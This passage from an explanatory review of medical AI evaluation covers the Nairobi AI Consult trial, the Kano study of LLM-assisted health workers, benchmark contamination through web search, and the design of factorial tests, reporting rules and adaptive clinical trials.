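A largely separate team then ran a randomised trial to test whether AI Consult improved patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with the same symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death.

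Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference was not statistically significant.

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, and the adjustment reversed the direction of the effect. This can happen when the groups are distributed differently across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI Consult group and 401 to the control group, and another contributed 90 and 585. If patients at the first clinic tended to do worse regardless of who treated them, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it is. The adjustment is reasonable, but a result that depends on it this much is weak evidence of a benefit.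 Agweyu and colleagues estimate an effect of between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

Clinicians in the trial wrote better notes with AI Consult. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a higher rating for the recorded diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36). The result for the treatment plan was almost the same. But some specific decisions measured in the trial hardly changed. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a fever when using the tool, compared with 79% without it. They also diagnosed high blood pressure and malnutrition at similar rates. The title of the University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, is therefore stronger than these counts justify.

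Clinicians often did not fully follow good advice. The experts judged GPT-4o's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of 1,000 red alerts. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of those cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28%. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. A better model could not improve already sound alerts much, but it might catch problems that GPT-4o never flagged. Reviewing red alerts cannot show how many such problems there were.

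A tool with an average effect near zero can still matter a great deal in rare cases. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinician at Penda who credits AI Consult with prompting a second look at a child the clinician would otherwise have sent home. A specialist later confirmed the diagnosis. One case cannot show how often this happens, but the trial's results are consistent with a benefit to a few patients per 1,000.

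The tool cost about $0.04 per patient to run, excluding the cost of building and supporting the software. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool (95% confidence interval $0.04 to $0.25), but the team chose that comparison after seeing the main results.

### Reviewers who never met the patient

The Nairobi studies judged clinical decisions largely from written notes. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested how reliable such reviews are. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker could then revise it. A physician at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patient, then rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

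After receiving the model's advice, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they said in 95% of cases that the model had helped them provide better care. The physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, but the revisions lowered that figure by only 0.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval from 4.0 lower to 2.2 higher). Fewer plans omitted a needed medicine, but more included an unnecessary test.

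For 59 of the patients, academic physicians also rated the plans from the records alone. They found errors much less often in the revised plans:

| Who judged the same 59 patients' plans | Change in the share of plans with an error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians, from the records | −15.8 points | −24 to −7 |
| Clinic physicians, who had examined the patients | −3.6 points | −13 to +6 |

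The team selected these patients because the clinic physician saw serious problems in the original plan or a large difference between the two versions, so the figures do not describe patients in general. The academic physicians may also have been right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and more highly trained doctors may have given more weight to their future risks. The clinic physicians, who had talked to the patients, may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work.

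Laboratory results, which don't depend on either group's opinion, showed little benefit. After the model's advice, health workers ordered 27 additional tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, with one positive result for each condition. They also dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative. Abaluck and colleagues found no significant improvement in whether patients with these three conditions would have received the right treatment.

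The health workers' notes may have left out important findings, which could explain part of the poor results. To check this, the researchers replaced the worker's description of each patient with the physician's and asked the model again. Its advice on tests moved somewhat closer to what the physician had ordered, but the rest barely changed. Missing information therefore seems to explain only a small part of the poor results, although the physician's notes may have been incomplete too.

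The health workers also filtered the advice poorly. Of the model's recommendations, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of those the workers followed. The Oxford result was similar, with 34% of the chatbots' suggestions and 38.7% of the participants' final choices correct. Three years of health training did not make the workers much better than members of the public at telling good advice from bad, at least when the physician's plan is the standard.

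The Kano results suggest some caution about the reductions in errors that Korom and colleagues found in Nairobi. The Nairobi reviewers also worked from records alone, and in Kano, reviewers who did so gave much more favourable assessments than the physicians who had met the patients. The Kano findings do not refute the Nairobi ones, because the software, staff and coaching were all different, and the Kano workers were writing plans that nobody would carry out.

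### Why this evidence reaches new models late

Studies with people can measure whether the person who has to act on advice understands it, which a benchmark cannot do. They also take time, but collecting the data is often the shorter part. Bean and colleagues finished the Oxford experiment in October 2024 and published it in February 2026. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled their patients in twelve weeks, submitted the paper five months after enrolment ended, and waited almost six more months for the journal to accept it. By then GPT-4o was two years old. The earlier Nairobi study was released as a preprint three months after it ended.

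Health outcomes add a further delay because serious events are rare in primary care. The AI Consult trial needed about 9,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. The number required grows as the effect shrinks, in proportion to:

(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. For a fall from 2% to 1.5%, the expression is 4.7 times as large, so the trial would need about 42,000 patients. Enrolling that many would take about a year at the rate these clinics enrolled people. The team's advisers estimated that detecting a modest change in hospital admissions and deaths would require more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

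## How to design a medical evaluation that matches real use

Few evaluators need a trial with thousands of patients. The right test depends on what they want to claim.

### Start from the claim

Suppose a hospital is considering a dosing assistant like the one in the anticoagulant example, a model that can search the patient's record, run a kidney-function calculator and look up drug labels. The hospital could make three different claims about it:

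| Claim | Suitable test | Evidence that would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows how kidney function affects doses | A bare prompt that includes the patient's figures | A score with label search switched on |
| The installed assistant finds the right dose | The complete product on realistic records, with its normal tools and time limits | A score for the same model in other software |
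| Doctors prescribe safer doses with the assistant | A trial in which some doctors have it and others do not | Experts' ratings of its answers |

A bare prompt without tools is the best test of what a model knows, because a search tool would let it look up the answer. The test is also cheap and easy to repeat, but it doesn't show whether the assistant installed in a clinic, with its tools, is safe or useful.

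*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that a trial supports conclusions only about the combination of model, clinicians and workflow that the researchers tested. If a pharmacist checked every dose during the trial, the result is weak evidence about a clinic with no pharmacist. The choice of outcome also matters, because a trial may show that automatic summaries save doctors time without showing that the summaries keep the clinical meaning.

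McKinney and colleagues describe an intermediate step called silent deployment, in which the assistant runs on the records of current patients but the doctors treating them don't see its answers. Evaluators can then find missing data, delays and wrong doses before they can affect a patient.

### Four conditions on the same questions

To find out whether tools still help after a model upgrade, an evaluator needs at least four conditions: an older and a current model, each with and without tools. This is a factorial design, which tests every combination of the two factors. The questions, instructions, grading and time limits should be the same in every condition.

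In a hypothetical example, a hospital writes 500 dosing questions. Each question gives the patient's age, weight and creatinine, so the test with tools adds only a calculator and the drug labels.

| | Tools off | Tools on | Gain from tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60% | 78% | 18 points |
| Current model | 80% | 86% | 6 points |
| Gain from the newer model | 20 points | 8 points | |

The interaction is the difference between the two gains from tools:

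interaction = (86 − 80) − (78 − 60) = −12 points

An interaction of zero would mean that tools help both models equally. Here they help the current model by 12 points less than the older one. A hospital that relied on a study of the older model would expect three times the benefit it would actually get.

A study that compared only the older model without tools and the current model with tools would find a 26-point gain but could not show how much came from each change. If the hospital upgrades the model first, the upgrade adds 20 points and the tools then add 6. If it adds the tools first, they add 18 points and the upgrade then adds 8.

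The current model gained less from the tools partly because it had fewer errors to correct. The tools removed 45% of the older model's errors, which fell from 40% of questions to 22%, and 30% of the current model's. If they had removed 45% of the current model's errors too, it would have scored 89%. The tools were therefore less effective for the current model by this measure as well, but the two models differ less than they do in accuracy gains. A report should give both the accuracy gain and the share of errors removed.

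The interaction is also harder to measure than either gain, because its estimate includes the uncertainty of both. If the estimates of the two gains are independent and equally precise, the interaction's margin of error is √2 (about 1.4) times that of a single gain. The evaluator would need twice as many questions to reduce it to the same size.

If the tools supply facts about the patient, a fifth condition is worth adding, in which the model gets a bare prompt with those facts pasted in. This separates the value of the information from the value of the rest of the harness.

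Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar grid of at least two models and two harnesses, and they ask researchers to report how often the models' ranking reverses. In their programming experiment, GPT-5.4 scored 2.5 points higher than GLM-5.1 in a minimal harness and 2 points lower in the most elaborate one. Each figure came from two runs of 100 tasks, so chance could explain gaps this small, but either way the ranking was too unreliable to guide a purchase.

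Researchers disagree about which harness to use. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tests every model in one simple, open harness, on the grounds that commercial ones change between releases and nobody can reproduce a score after an update. That makes sense for comparing models, but a hospital needs to know how the particular product it will use performs. *When Agents Fail* (2026) takes a middle course by giving four harnesses the same permissions and budgets while keeping each one's own prompts and memory management. It repeats every task four times.

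### Counting the losses as well as the gains

In the invented example, the current model answered every question both with and without tools, so the evaluator can see which answers changed:

| | Right with tools | Wrong with tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without tools | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Wrong without tools | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 430 | 70 | 500 |

The tools gained 50 correct answers and lost 20. The size of the effect and its uncertainty follow from those two numbers and the total:

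```
gain             (50 − 20) ÷ 500                          = 6.0 points
standard error   √(50 + 20 − (50 − 20)² ÷ 500) ÷ 500      ≈ 1.65 points
95% interval     6.0 ± 1.96 × 1.65                        ≈ 2.8 to 9.2 points
```

McNemar's test, which McKinney and colleagues list for paired results like these, checks whether the changes split evenly. If the tools made no difference, about 35 of the 70 changes would go each way, and a split at least as uneven as 50 to 20 would occur less than once in 1,000 tries. Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. If the same two scores came from separate sets of 500 questions, the interval would be wider, from 1.4 to 10.6 points.

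The report should give the number of answers the tools corrected and the number they spoiled, as well as the net gain of 6.0 points. Here the tools corrected 50 answers and spoiled 20, which is 5% of those the model had right without them. The hospital needs to know this because the same net gain could have come from correcting 30 answers and spoiling none. In Buskila's MedQA experiment, a change of less than one point was the net result of 156 gains and 145 losses. Clinicians should read all 20 spoiled answers. If most of them come from an outdated label or a wrong entry in the calculator, the developer may be able to fix the fault and keep the gains.

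Some answers would change even if the evaluator repeated the same condition, so each question needs several runs. In this example, a question counts as correct if the model answers it correctly in at least two of three runs. A question that the model answers correctly 90% of the time would fail in 10% of single runs, but in fewer than 3% of these majority results. A doctor normally sees only one answer, so the report should also give the average score for a single run and the share of questions that the model answered correctly in all three runs.

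Running the same 500 questions three times still covers only 500 cases, so treating the answers as 1,500 independent results would make the confidence interval too narrow.

### Cases that resemble the work

The 500 questions include the patient's figures, so they don't test whether the assistant can find those figures by itself. To support a claim about the installed product, the evaluator needs cases from real or realistic records. McKinney and colleagues suggest taking consecutive cases, meaning every patient who meets the criteria during a set period, because hand-picked cases tend to be textbook ones. They also recommend testing at more than one hospital, since developers may have fitted the software to the place where they built it.

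The patient record must stop at the moment of the decision. If a sepsis detection test includes the antibiotics a doctor ordered after recognizing sepsis, a model can infer the diagnosis from the treatment. In the dosing case, a later order for 5 mg would reveal the answer.

If users ask follow-up questions, the harness should pass the whole conversation to the model, since TietAI's system gained several points from that correction alone. Products for patients also need tests with real people, because simulated patients in the Oxford study predicted poorly how real ones would do.

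Some cases should lack a fact that the answer depends on. The evaluator could delete last week's weight from a copy of each dosing case, so that the right response is to ask for a new measurement. A clinician should check that the altered record still makes sense. The evaluator should report separate rates for answering without the weight and for asking for one that is already in the record, because agents that audited patients' charts made both kinds of error.

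A run that ends without an answer should count as a failure, but the report should list such runs separately. In *MedicalHarness*, harnesses often differed more in how many runs produced an answer than in how good the answers were.

### Search that cannot find the answer key

A model with web search can find a test's questions and answers online. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, using six public sets of medical questions. Copies of many of these questions appear on exam-preparation sites, forums and data repositories. Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent that searches repeatedly, found pages with the answer for 24% of the MedMCQA questions and about 3% of the MedQA questions. The risk also varies between agents. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA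 questions.

Web access raised Tongyi's overall MedMCQA score from 72.5% to 87.3%. The agent scored 84.4% on questions where its search turned up sites associated with the benchmark but no copy of the question or answer, and 97.5% on questions where it found the answer. Wang and colleagues estimate that such leaks inflated scores by up to 4%, so most of the gain from web access probably came from legitimate searching.

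Recommended safeguards against leaks are closed test environments, complete search logs, and private or newly generated questions. Blocking a few well-known sites is not enough because many others hold copies of the questions. A closed collection of documents is safer, but it cannot test a product whose main feature is live web search. Testing such a product requires unpublished questions, although the company that runs it may keep a copy. Search logs let evaluators check for leaks afterwards. On one question set, an automatic detector found 83% of the leaks that human reviewers had identified and raised no false alarms.

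The documents need a date as well. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) describes TrialGPT 2.0, a system that finds clinical trials a patient could join. For tests on past cases, its developers fixed the code, prompt, model, search settings and list of trials in advance. For new patients, they recorded the code, prompt, model and search settings, and the system searched the current version of a local list that changed every week. They claim their results only for the settings and lists used in each test. Similarly, a dosing test should record the edition of each drug label and base the reference answer on that edition.

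### Graders, harm and cost

McKinney and colleagues advise keeping an LLM grader fixed throughout a study and choosing one from a different family than the models under test. Clinicians should regrade a sample of the answers, and evaluators should compare how often the grader agrees with the clinicians to how often the clinicians agree with one another. The choice of grader moved one system's HealthBench Professional score by almost ten points, so it is sensible to use at least two graders and publish the results from each. The clinicians' sample should include answers on which the graders agree, because two models can make the same mistake.

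A count of errors doesn't distinguish a missing footnote from a fatal dose. Suppose three of the 20 lost answers recommend a dangerous overdose, while only one of the 50 gained answers corrects one. The tools have raised accuracy by six points but added two more dangerous errors than they removed. Numbers this small could easily be due to chance, so the evaluator should add more cases in which an error would be dangerous. Clinicians should agree on the severity scale before they see any results. McKinney and colleagues describe a hospital project in which physicians recorded the type of each error in AI-written discharge summaries, how severe the harm could be and how likely that harm was.

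Evaluators should report cost alongside accuracy. If an answer costs $0.01 without tools and $0.05 with them, the 500 questions cost $20 more with tools, or about $0.67 for each of the 30 additional correct answers. This is trivial compared with the cost of a doctor's time, but some harnesses use many times more tokens than others for similar accuracy, as Vats and Golev found in programming. Evaluators should also measure response times at busy hours, outages, and the time staff spend checking answers.

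### What the reporting rules require

Several guidelines already tell researchers what to publish, but they cover different kinds of study.

| Guideline or proposal | Intended for | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM | Medical studies that use language models | 19 main items and 50 subitems, including performance on the specific task |
| CHART | Studies of chatbots that give health advice | Among other things, which model the researchers tested |
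| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials | System version, place in clinical care, how people used it, errors |
| VERSIO-AI | Tests of a named, ready-made model | 13 items on the model, its settings and the conclusion |
| Six practices for claim currency | Conclusions that new models could overturn | A dated claim and a plan for updating it |
| Harness Card | Agents | Seven layers of the software around the model |

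Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI because no established guideline fits the most common kind of study, in which researchers put questions to an existing model. Its 13 items include the exact model version, the reason for choosing it, the dates of testing, reasoning mode, tools, scaffolding, prompts and number of runs. The last item is whether the conclusion matches the evidence.

They also suggest that journals reject papers that omit the model version, the reasoning mode, or whether the claim concerns the frontier, a deployed system or a cheaper tier. The separate VERSIO-AI specification instead requires the model version and test date, and the authors have not yet reconciled the two rules. Neither rule covers tools, so researchers could satisfy both without reporting whether the model could search a patient's record, which in medicine can determine whether a task is possible at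 all. Medical journals should add tools and scaffolding to any minimum they adopt.

Zhang and colleagues propose a Harness Card that covers those two items in more detail. It describes seven layers: where the agent runs, its tools, what enters its context, how it retries, what it logs, how it checks its work and what it needs permission to do. Tang and Wang have adapted the same layers to health care. But *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), which reviewed 325 experiments with coding agents, notes that the card leaves out the harness version, the date of the experiments and the cost. The version and date are essential, because a company can update a harness without renaming it.

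Iacono recommends six practices. Authors should state what kind of claim they are making, record the full setup, and note at acceptance which newer systems have appeared. They should also choose in advance a small set of cases for testing a successor system, publish any update as a separate dated version, and name the event or date that will prompt the next review.

Guidelines have little effect if journals do not enforce them. CONSORT-AI already requires trials to report the algorithm's version, but Bin Tareaf and colleagues found a version or similar detail in the title or abstract of only half the randomised trials that named a model. The full papers may report it more often. A check at submission, which the team argues would be enough, would solve the reporting problem, but even a fully documented test without tools cannot show what tools would have added.

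### A model methods statement

For the invented dosing study, a statement that covers the main points of these proposals might read:

> Our claim covers only this dosing assistant as configured in November 2026. Between 9 and 13 November, we tested Model A (snapshot of 15 August 2025) and Model B (snapshot of 1 October 2026) through the developer's programming interface, with reasoning effort set to high. Each model answered 500 unpublished questions three times with tools and three times without, in a new session each time. The tools were a kidney-function calculator and a search of drug labels as they stood on 1 November. The harness (version 3.2; code and prompts in the supplement) blocked all other web access and ended a run after 20 tool calls or two minutes. We counted a question as right if at least two of its three runs were right, and counted runs without an answer as wrong. Two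 models from other developers graded the answers, and two pharmacists regraded 100 of them without knowing the condition. Tools raised Model B's score from 80.0% to 86.0% (difference 6.0 points, 95% confidence interval 2.8 to 9.2). With tools, it got 50 questions right that it had missed without them, but missed 20 that it had got right, and three of those 20 errors were dangerous overdoses. Answers cost an average of $0.01 without tools and $0.05 with them. We have not tested Model C, which the developer released on 20 November. We will rerun 100 preselected questions by May 2027, and also whenever the hospital changes the model or the label search.

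### Deciding what to rerun

Iacono argues that repeating every study whenever a company releases a model would be costly and often unnecessary, and proposes updating individual claims instead of whole papers. For example, a claim that current models cannot calculate doses needs a new test after a major release, but a finding that doctors ignore alerts that arrive too late probably does not. Iacono applied this rule to the audit of 40 studies and reran nothing, because a newer model would not change how old the tested models had been.

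Much of the expense comes from writing cases and agreeing on the answers, which researchers do only once if they keep the test in a reusable form. The complete dosing study needs 6,000 answers (500 questions, four conditions and three runs), which cost $180 at the invented prices. Long agent tasks cost much more. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged $4.12 per task in the InclusionMed index, so three runs of 100 such tasks would cost about $1,240, still far less than a new clinical study. Clinicians would also have to check a sample of the new answers, which adds to the cost.

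A smaller rerun can show whether the full one is worthwhile. Testing Model C on 100 of the dosing questions, with tools off and on and three runs each, takes 600 answers. Iacono suggests choosing difficult cases, important types of failure and cases where an error would be dangerous. Such a selection cannot estimate the new model's overall score, and if it consists mostly of questions the old model got wrong, it will favour the new one by chance alone. The set should therefore also include a random sample and questions the old model got right. If the old model is still available, it should answer the same questions again.

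Even a random sample of 100 questions leaves a margin of error of about eight points around a score of 80%, so it can reveal a large change but not a small one. Iacono acknowledges that nobody has tested how well small reruns predict the results of full ones.

When an evaluation is reused, a product's score can rise on that test without improving on others if developers see the questions or adjust the product after each round of results. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping the questions private and replacing some each year, while leaving a fixed set so that scores can be compared over time.

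### Trials in which the model can change

Trials are the hardest studies to repeat. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest making the model a replaceable part of the trial instead of its subject. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, a 2026 study of science tutoring in schools, offers a way to decide when this is reasonable. It separates the technology from what the software does for pupils, such as giving feedback on their errors. The technology may change within months, while what the software does may stay the same for years. By that reasoning, a model update does not always create a new treatment.

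AI Consult, the alert system in the Nairobi clinics, checked the record as the clinician worked, and GPT-4o was only one part of it. A trial plan could have allowed a newer model to replace GPT-4o if it missed no more of the dangerous errors in a fixed set of records than GPT-4o did and still answered within three seconds.

Adaptive platform trials offer a way to evaluate AI systems as new versions appear. These trials test several treatments under one master protocol, and *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* explains how new versions of an AI system could join as additional groups while older ones leave under rules set in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration has a related procedure for medical devices that use machine learning, called the predetermined change control plan. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*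 points to a precedent in early-stage trials that have used accumulating results to assign patients to treatments for more than 30 years.

*Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* raises the main danger, which is that an update reaches patients before anyone has checked it. The fixed set of records guards against this, and a period of silent deployment would add protection. Each new version also needs a comparison group from the same months. Penda's clinicians left fewer alerts unresolved as they gained experience and received coaching, so comparing a new model's patients with those from the previous season could attribute the clinicians' improvement to the model.

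A trial that allows the model to be replaced still needs many patients. In a trial of 9,000 patients, about 4,500 would have a clinician with the tool. If three models took equal turns, each would cover 1,500 patients, and at a failure rate of 2%, about 30 of those patients would have a treatment failure. That is too few to show that one model led to better health than another. The trial could estimate the benefit of giving clinicians the alert system with an up-to-date model, and researchers could compare the models on the fixed set of records. If a later version began ordering tests by itself, it would need a new trial because its function would have changed.
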